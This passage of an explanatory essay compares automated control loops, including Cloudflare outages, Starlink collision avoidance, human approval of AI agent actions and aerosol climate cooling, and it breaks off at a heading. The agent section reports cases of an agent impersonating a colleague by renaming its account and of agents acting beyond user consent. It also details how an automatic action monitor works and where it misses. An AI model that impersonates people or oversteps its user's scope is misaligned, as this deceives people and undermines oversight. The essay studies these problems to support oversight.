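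Cloudflare also changed how it distributes settings. It had long released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and automatically went back to the old version if errors rose. Changes to settings skipped these stages and reached most of the network within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that such speed was rarely necessary, and most internal changes to settings now go through similar stages. If software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. An error like November's should now affect only a small share of traffic before the system reverses it without human intervention.

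On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare caused an outage by introducing an automatic task to delete internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. Staff had done this by hand, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that the task was meant to replace a dangerous manual step. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a badly written query returned every customer's address blocks instead of only those due for deletion. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. An operator removing one customer's addresses might also have made a mistake, but would hardly have deleted a thousand others.

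The task withdrew the blocks gradually, so the engineer had time to save three quarters of them. At that pace, it would have withdrawn every block in a little over three hours. Cloudflare planned to add an automatic pause for changes that happen too fast or affect too many customers. If the task had needed a person's permission to continue after 50 withdrawals, routine deletions could still have run unattended, and the faulty query would have disconnected 50 blocks instead of 1,100.

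## Satellite collision avoidance

When Cloudflare's engineer stopped the faulty deletion task, the addresses it had not yet withdrawn stayed in service. Stopping the software that steers satellites is riskier, because the satellites keep crossing each other's paths without it. At an altitude of 550 km, they travel at about 7.6 km a second. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest fleet, made more than 200,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026 without needing a person to approve each one. SpaceX could afford to hire people to approve them, but most of the fleet's recorded failures came from poor information about the other object, and an approver would have had the same poor information.

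### From a warning to a manoeuvre

CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* listed about 32,000 tracked objects in Earth orbit in November 2026, including nearly 17,000 active satellites. Operators send the US Space Force the predicted paths of their satellites. Every eight hours, a Space Force squadron compares these paths with its catalogue and sends warnings of close approaches. Each warning gives the predicted positions of both objects and the uncertainty in them.

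From these, an operator calculates the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and large compared with the objects, the probability is roughly

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted distance between the objects at their closest, σ is the uncertainty in that distance, and R is the distance at which they would touch. If R is 10 metres, d is 1 km and σ is 500 metres, the probability of collision is about 2.7 in 100,000. If better tracking cuts σ to 200 metres and d stays the same, the probability falls to about 5 in a billion. Many warnings therefore turn out to need no action once new measurements arrive.

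Analysts at the European Space Agency (ESA) review the serious collision warnings. According to ESA's *Automating collision avoidance*, a typical satellite in low orbit receives hundreds of warnings a week. About two of them need detailed follow-up, which takes an analyst hours. ESA moves a satellite if the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000.

Starlink satellites plan their avoidance manoeuvres on board, as Hejduk, Miller and colleagues describe in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*. SpaceX requests warnings for a wide region around each satellite's path and uploads them to the satellite, so the software can also account for objects that would pose a risk only if the satellite changed course. About every ten minutes, the software predicts the satellite's path for the next 48 hours and checks it against the warnings. If it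 finds a high risk, it changes the planned path and checks again until the path is safe enough. The satellite then sends the plan to the ground and usually carries out the manoeuvre within about five hours.

SpaceX's staff take no part in most of these manoeuvres. They are on call to deal with other operators, and they can order a satellite to hold its course if the other operator prefers to move its own satellite, according to a SpaceX statement quoted by Tesmanian.

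### How often Starlink satellites manoeuvre

SpaceX reports its manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission twice a year. The latest figures come from SpaceX (2026), and the earlier ones from press reports of previous filings.

| Period | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| June–November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024–May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June–November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025–May 2026 | 207,152 |

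The number of maneuvers almost tripled between the first two periods, but SpaceX had also lowered the collision probability at which its satellites move. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding therefore cautioned against reading the rise as a measure of how dangerous the orbit had become. The threshold is now 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that SpaceX calls the industry standard. At the probability of 2.7 in 100,000 in the example above, a Starlink satellite would move but an ESA satellite would not.

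Manoeuvres per satellite rose from 36 a year in the second half of 2025 to about 42 in the latest period. This accounts for roughly half of the increase in total manoeuvres, and growth in the fleet accounts for the rest.

With such a strict threshold, most manoeuvres respond to close approaches that would almost certainly not have ended in a collision. If all 207,152 manoeuvres had each responded to a risk of 3 in 10 million, they would have prevented an expected 0.06 collisions in total. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000 each time, they would have prevented about 21. The filing doesn't break the manoeuvres down by probability, so the true figure could be anywhere in a wide range.

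### How many people approval would take

The number of reviewers needed is the number of events per year times the hours per review, divided by the hours in a working year. The table assumes 1,800 working hours a year and one reviewer per event, and makes no allowance for busy periods. The manoeuvre count covers the year to May 2026. The warning estimates apply ESA's rates to a fleet of 10,000 satellites, taking "hundreds" of warnings a week to mean 200.

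| What people review | Events per year | Time per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manoeuvre, briefly | 355,848 | 1 minute | 3 |
| Each manoeuvre, with some checking | 355,848 | 10 minutes | 33 |
| Each manoeuvre, with full analysis | 355,848 | 2 hours | 395 |
| Warnings that ESA would give to an analyst | 1.04 million | 2 hours | 1,156 |
| All warnings, briefly | 104 million | 1 minute | 963 |

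The warning counts are rough estimates because ESA's satellites fly at different altitudes, several warnings can concern the same encounter, and SpaceX's wide search region produces extra warnings.

Starlink, which had $11.4 billion in revenue in 2025 according to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026), could easily afford 33 reviewers. The harder problem is the risk of approval fatigue. About seven reviewers would be on duty at any time, each approving a manoeuvre every ten minutes. Nearly all the plans would be harmless, and refusing one would rarely make a visible difference. It would be more useful for people to fully analyse the warnings that ESA would give to an analyst, but this would require over a thousand people and repeat calculations that software does well.

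### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In 2019 people still negotiated close approaches between satellites by email. ESA (2019) describes one between Aeolus, its wind-measuring satellite, and Starlink 44, one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's fleet. About a week ahead, US tracking data showed that the two might meet at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September.

ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and within a day SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move its satellite. On Thursday evening the probability of a collision passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. It had risen to about 1 in 1,000 when ESA made its final decision on Sunday. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, about 45 minutes before the predicted encounter, to pass safely above the other satellite.

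SpaceX's staff had days to reconsider but didn't know that the risk had grown. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) attributes their not knowing to a bug in SpaceX's alert system. The first exchange still helped ESA plan its manoeuvre, because it could assume that Starlink 44 would stay on course. ESA said that nobody was at fault, but called negotiation by email "archaic" and asked for traffic rules and more automation.

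### Two close approaches in late 2025

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in which another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Only five hours beforehand, the other satellite changed course, which cut the predicted distance to about 60 metres. Its operator had not shared the plan. SpaceX's tracking system, which uses the star cameras on its satellites, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour.

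SpaceX suggests that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. That is plausible if approval meant a process like the one in 2019, but less plausible if it meant a ten-minute check. If the Starlink satellite needed to fire its thrusters 45 minutes before the closest approach, as Aeolus did, there were still about three hours to spare. However, someone would have had to be on duty with the new data, which came from a fast tracking system that SpaceX was promoting to other operators.

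In the other case, the automatic system may not have been able to respond. On 12 December 2025 an object from a launch by the Chinese company CAS Space passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, according to a SpaceX executive. Particle News reported that two tracking firms could not yet confirm the details. CAS Space said it had chosen its launch time to avoid known objects and that the encounter came almost 48 hours after the object separated from the rocket.

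Newly launched objects can go untracked for days. Launch screening ends before the Space Force has catalogued them, and cataloguing can take from a day to several weeks. SpaceX's filing lists three events from that launch in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended, though it is unclear from the filing whether the 200-metre pass was one of them.

SpaceX recorded 22 such failures in the latest period, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Twelve involved inconsistent radar tracking, and five involved newly launched objects. Three occurred when the website that distributes the warnings was down. In the remaining two, the other operator had supplied an inaccurate path or none at all. SpaceX attributes none of the 22 to a bad decision by its software. This is the company's own account, and it cannot include close approaches that nobody detected, but it suggests that better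 data would prevent more failures than human approval would.

*Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (2026) notes that no Starlink satellite has collided with anything. The fleet's record so far gives little reason to add an approval step.

### Agreeing who moves

Two automatic systems can each choose a safe manoeuvre and still put their satellites on a collision course. Suppose satellite B is due to pass 100 metres above satellite A. If A climbs 300 metres, it will pass 200 metres above B. If B climbs 200 metres instead, it will pass 300 metres above A. If both climb, they arrive at the same altitude.

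A check made before the other satellite's plan is known can be out of date by the time of the manoeuvre, as happened with the delayed Enactor's check in Amazon's outage. Making one fleet responsible for all avoidance is not enough, because the other might make a routine adjustment at the same time. Hejduk and colleagues concluded that two automatic fleets could not resolve this with the slow exchange of plans available in 2023.

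Operators have tried several rules:

- **One side always moves.** Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX does all the avoiding. NASA shares its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. This works, but it limits NASA's freedom to respond quickly and would be hard to extend to many large fleets.
- **Responsibility changes with time.** When another satellite passes through Starlink's altitudes, its operator usually has the first chance to move. SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter, so it can still act if the other operator fails to.
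- **One side claims the manoeuvre.** NASA and SpaceX tested this with Starling, a group of four NASA satellites that also steer themselves. Starling accepted responsibility through a shared screening service, then planned and made the manoeuvre automatically, as NASA reports.

In the Starling test, the method replaced calls and emails that could make planning take several days. People still set the rules but no longer had to negotiate each encounter. The test involved two cooperative operators and a small fleet, so it does not show how the method would work between competitors.

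The rules work only if operators share their plans quickly. SpaceX's screening service usually returns results in under a minute, according to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, compared with the Space Force's eight-hour cycle. The Office of Space Commerce says that a US government service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space, had 87 pilot organisations with more than 11,380 satellites by October 2026. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their satellites' paths nor contact details. Ten satellites belonging to other operators accounted for 13,541 Starlink manoeuvres in the latest period, or 6.5% of the total.

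One manoeuvre can also set off others within a single fleet. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) describes a case in which avoiding one piece of debris led to 27 more manoeuvres among Starlink satellites. The largest such chain had 41 manoeuvres. A person approving the first manoeuvre would have had to foresee the rest to judge its full effect.

### How soon a collision could follow if manoeuvres stopped

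Thiele and colleagues estimated how long it would take two tracked objects to come close enough to collide if every satellite lost the ability to manoeuvre and control its orientation. They call this the CRASH Clock. The estimate was 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days on 4 May 2026.

They divided low orbit into shells 1 km thick, counted the objects in each, and treated them like gas particles moving at random. For satellites in one shell, the expected number of collisions per second is

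½ × n² × A × v × V

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area within which two satellites might hit each other, v is their average relative speed and V is the volume of the shell. The factor of ½ avoids counting each pair twice.

Around Starlink's main altitude of 550 km, n is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ satellites per cubic kilometre, or one in every 5 million cubic kilometres. The relative speed is about 10 km a second. The value of A is 300 square metres, which corresponds to satellites passing within 10 metres of each other. In a region 30 km thick, these values give about 0.09 possible collisions a day, or one every 11 days. Adding up all altitudes and types of object gives the figure of 5.5 days.

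The chance of at least one possible collision within time t after control is lost is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T is the clock's value. The chance within 24 hours was 17% in June 2025 and about 33% in May 2026. For a loss of control lasting 14 hours, about as long as Amazon's outage, the chance would now be about 21%.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a possible collision. Two satellites whose centres pass within 10 metres of each other may still miss. Using distances about half as large raises the June 2025 value from 5.5 days to 23. Thiele and colleagues defend the larger distance because a Starlink V2 mini is about 29 metres long, so its average area understates how far it can reach when tumbling. They acknowledge that a policy based on probable rather than possible collisions would need the 23-day value.

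Real satellites also don't move at random, because operators space them out within a constellation, and some of that spacing would last for a while after control stopped. The team compared its formula with simulations that used the actual orbits, and the rates of close approaches agreed to within a factor of two. This is good evidence for the method, though the simulations left out atmospheric drag and counted approaches within 100 metres or 1 km rather than collisions.

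In *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, Lawler (2026), a co-author of the study, acknowledges that every operator losing control at once is a worst case, and lists an exceptional solar storm, a bad software update and a cyberattack as possible causes. The estimate for collisions involving Starlink alone was about 6 days, so a fault in one company's software could create most of the danger without every operator losing control.

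The first version of the study put the June 2025 value at 2.8 days. The authors revised it after comments from other experts, but some news articles still give the original figure. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who was not involved, told Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that the exact number matters less than the trend. Under either definition of a collision, the value fell roughly thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025.

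A kill switch that halted all manoeuvres would be dangerous within days, whereas stopping a programme to cool the planet with aerosols would cause harm more slowly. Atmospheric drag eventually brings dead satellites down, but SpaceX estimated that a satellite that failed at about 460 km in June 2026 would take almost ten months to fall. Operators need a fallback that keeps satellites manoeuvring, such as a second source of warnings or an older version of the software.

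### When there is too much debris to avoid

A collision would also make the loop's job harder. Each one can create thousands of fragments, which cause further collisions, a feedback that researchers call the Kessler syndrome. Most models assume that satellites continue to avoid the same share of threats however much debris there is. Gopalan and Honnappa instead let avoidance get worse as the tracking and planning systems become overloaded. In their model, the share of threats that a satellite fails to avoid is

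α₀ + (1 − α₀) × q / (q + Q)

Here q is the number of fragments, α₀ is the failure rate when there are none, and Q measures the system's capacity. If α₀ is 5%, the failure rate rises to about 14% when q is a tenth of Q, and to 53% when q equals Q.

With this change, the same launch rate can lead to a little debris or a lot, depending on what happened before. Once an orbit has filled with debris, it clears only if operators cut launches well below the rate that filled it. More reliable avoidance allows more launches but makes recovery harder. In one example, reducing α₀ from 10% to 0.5% raised the highest sustainable launch rate by 56%, but the cut needed to recover grew from 15% to 39%.

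The model covers a single band of altitudes with illustrative numbers, so it cannot be used to estimate how close Starlink's orbits are to such a threshold. It does show how good automatic control could hide a growing problem, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. After the launch rate passes the sustainable limit, debris stays low for a while before it jumps. A regulator who waited for debris to rise before limiting launches would therefore act too late.

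## AI agents and the approval of their actions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Unlike a satellite, which keeps moving while its operators decide what to do, an agent can usually wait for a person without causing harm. Developers therefore made many agents request the user's permission before they act. But nearly all of these requests are harmless, so users are prone to approval fatigue, in which they approve requests without checking them carefully. In one test with more than a thousand people, 86% approved a dangerous command.

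### The agent's loop and three ways to step in

At each turn, the model reads the user's request and a record of everything done so far, then chooses a tool and an action. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software stops it.

One bad step by an agent can affect everything it does afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone approving each action could have refused the renaming, or ended the wait if they were only monitoring the agent.

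Each of the usual ways to step in has its own weakness.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the person is most likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Approves or refuses each action beforehand | Information, if they have stopped reading the requests |
| Automatic approval with interruption | Watches and stops the agent if something looks wrong | Time, because a command may finish before they react |
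| Review of finished work | Checks the result and corrects it | Means, if the agent has done something irreversible |

In 2025 most companies using AI agents appear to have given people frequent chances to intervene. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the output. Interviews with 20 teams suggested that they kept runs short because they did not trust agents to be reliable over longer ones.

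The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and agents have become much more capable since the survey closed in October 2025. The survey also did not measure how many mistakes the human checks caught.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to get a task done and also guard against the agent's mistakes, and every permission prompt interrupts the first job for the sake of the second. Repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, users would also have to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions and their results, which accumulate faster than anyone can read them.

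In the longer term, people who delegate their work may lose skill, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in training. If a developer treats users' approval as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approval counts as much as a careful one. Training could then favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval more likely.

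One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine user can judge a page before acting on it, but an agent's user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, with no new experiments. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others, so it helps to consider approval fatigue and lost skill separately.

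### What people catch when they approve actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

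To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the best available measurement of approval fatigue. Fatigue is only part of the problem, though, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

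The testers had little at stake because the code was not theirs and nothing they approved could do damage. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product.

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent was hardly faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

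In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete data or to gain wider privileges. If so, they should review dangerous commands better than routine ones. The survey did not test this, and people can misjudge how well they have checked something.

### What people catch when they review finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people reviewing code that an agent had written. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a fault that the tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

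One of the hidden faults was in a program that totalled a member's charges. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake at once, because the total should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a usable result. The table shows how far they got.

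| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults without such a targeted check. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

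Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the fault but did not recognise it. These are the study's clearest candidates for automation bias, though some may have been misreadings. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced such output, so the more common problem was not knowing what to test. More time to approve the code would have helped them only if they had used it to think of a better test.

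More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. This supports the premise that a loss of skill would weaken oversight, but the study did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show that using agents causes such a loss. People who often delegated work to agents did neither better nor worse than others.

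Direct evidence of lost skill is more limited. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this doesn't measure whether a programmer can still spot a fault. Exposure is high enough for an effect to build up, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week with it.

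The results also depend heavily on the task. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing program but only 8% in another. The tasks were short and the researchers had planted the faults, so the overall rate of 39% is not a sound estimate for professional software development.

### Replacing the person with an automatic check

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic, actions that only read information and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead immediately, and a separate model checks the rest. The model first makes a quick, cautious decision, then takes longer to reconsider any action it would block.

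The checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic ran the check on the dangerous commands from the tester study. The table combines the testers' results with those of the check. Its middle cells follow from the published totals and the number of commands on which the testers and the check disagreed.

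| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check caught 89% of the commands. Using both the check and the testers would have caught hardly any more, because the testers refused only six of the 116 that the check had missed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes the general problem for pairs of roles in software development, such as writing code and testing it:

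chance that a flaw gets past both = (average failure rate of the first) × (average failure rate of the second) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the testers and the check tend to fail on the same cases. If they had failed independently, 9.5% of the dangerous commands (86.4% × 11.0%) would have got past both, but 10.4% did. The commands that were hard for the software to recognise were apparently hard for people too.

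The automatic check did somewhat worse on mistakes that agents had made in real use. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

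Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

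None of these studies measures how much review a given level of reliability requires, but a simple calculation gives an idea. If a share p of an agent's actions is dangerous and no more than a share r may get through, review must catch at least

1 − r/p

of the dangerous ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a company can accept one in 100,000. Review must then catch 99%. The table applies the results of Anthropic's test to 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous.

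| Type of review | Share of dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 |
| Testers who have seen 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 86 |
| Automatic check | 89% | 11 |
| Automatic check and a tester | 89.6% | 10 |
| The company's target | 99% | 1 |

The other way to meet the target is to reduce p. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, review would need to catch 90% of those, which is close to what the check achieved. Companies can reduce p by restricting what an agent can do. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had an agent that wrote bug reports for engineers but could not change the live system.

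### Whether people look harder at fewer requests

Fewer approval requests could help people focus their attention better, because a person with ten important decisions can study each one more closely than a person with a hundred trivial ones. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They recommend reserving people for decisions that need human judgement, and grouping related actions so a user can review them together.

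Some usage data seem to support this. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual actions, so they do engage with larger questions. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users, but they also interrupt more often. They interrupt about 9% of work steps, compared with about 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. But new users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action at the prompt, so the higher rate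 doesn't mean that experienced users catch more mistakes. Anthropic also acknowledges, in a text reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the shift towards automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

In a more direct test, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The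 third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
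| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Seven of the second group's ten approval requests concerned unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 in the first group. Members of the second group also spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of eight, but they approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people were stricter when a larger share of the requests concerned such actions.

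The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was about to act. Its 67% approval rate cannot be compared directly with the other groups' rates, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But this group blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points.

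Participants took about 11 minutes on average, so the study could not show whether fewer requests help people who would otherwise answer them all day. Some of the unrequested actions were also ones a user might welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in all three groups allowed. The experiment still weakens the idea that people will examine requests more critically just because there are fewer of them.

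Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to find out whether users still notice them. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that noticing an error sharpens people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep people alert, and they would add to users' workload.

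The stronger reason to reduce permission prompts is that software can now do much of the filtering. The code-editor company Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats under its automatic review interrupt the user at all. This saves users a lot of effort, but its safety depends mainly on what the automatic review catches.

### Ten thousand agents at once

With enough agents, approving each action becomes impractical however attentive the reviewers are. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If each agent had asked for approval once an hour and each approval took 30 seconds, about 83 people would have had to review requests around the clock. If each agent had asked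 once a minute, keeping up would have required 5,000 people.

The run did not need that kind of approval, because a computer could check the finished proof. A wrong step in a proof wastes computing time but does no damage elsewhere. Agents that delete files, spend money or send messages can cause harm that a final check cannot undo. A company could require these agents to get a person's approval after a set number of irreversible actions, the kind of limit that would have contained Cloudflare's faulty deletion task.

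Agents that work together do not always correct each other's errors. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The analysis covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents catch errors in successful ones.

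### When AI helps to build its successor

AI companies also use agents to develop new models. This creates a slower loop, in which each model helps to build a stronger one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that in October the agents used in the company's research completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

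The figures suggest that people are losing some unplanned opportunities to intervene. A researcher who spends three hours on a task has many chances to notice that something is wrong, whereas one who hands it to an agent may look only at the result. The figures cover tasks that people handed to agents, so they do not show that agents could do 46% of OpenAI's research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a human checkpoint for this loop in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Companies would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

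The waiting period would give people time, but an intervention point also requires information, authority and a means of acting. In the rest of the plan, testing would provide the information, and the power to block training would provide the other two. If a company produced a much stronger model once a year and the wait held up all work on the next one, each cycle would take 16–25% longer. The wait would slow development less if researchers could continue working with older models in the meantime.

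David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Anthropic does have an interest in the rules, and a large company can bear the cost of evaluators and delays more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would apply to Anthropic's own strongest models and would largely spare small companies that do not build such models. The waiting period's value as a safeguard depends on what evaluators could find in 60 to 90 days.

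If the evaluators rely on AI for testing, they may miss the same faults as the developers. Ghanem argues that overlapping training data or a common origin can give models the same blind spots, which would fit the correlated errors Ross and colleagues found in models' trading decisions. Conventional testing tools and formal proofs can restore some independence for the kinds of fault they cover. In Ghanem's view, people would still have to decide what the system should do, answer for the result, and be able to stop the process.

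## Proposals to cool the planet with feedback-controlled aerosols

Climate scientists have simulated a system that regulates the Earth's temperature, though no one operates one. Once a year, software compares the planet's temperature with a target and adjusts the amount of reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. A person would have plenty of time to review each yearly decision, but it could take decades to find out how the particles had affected a particular region. By then, it might be dangerous to stop adding them suddenly.

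### How the particles would cool the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection would imitate large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather, where the gas forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight into space. According to the Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), cooling the planet by 1°C would take 8–16 million tonnes of the gas a year. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 released about 18 million tonnes.

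The particles do not stay up for long. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, use a decay time of one year, so the share left after t years is e^(−t). If the flights stopped, 92% would remain after a month, but less than half after nine months. The greenhouse gases that cause most of the warming last much longer, so people might have to keep replacing the particles for many decades or even centuries. The particles also would not stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

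### The controller and its three targets

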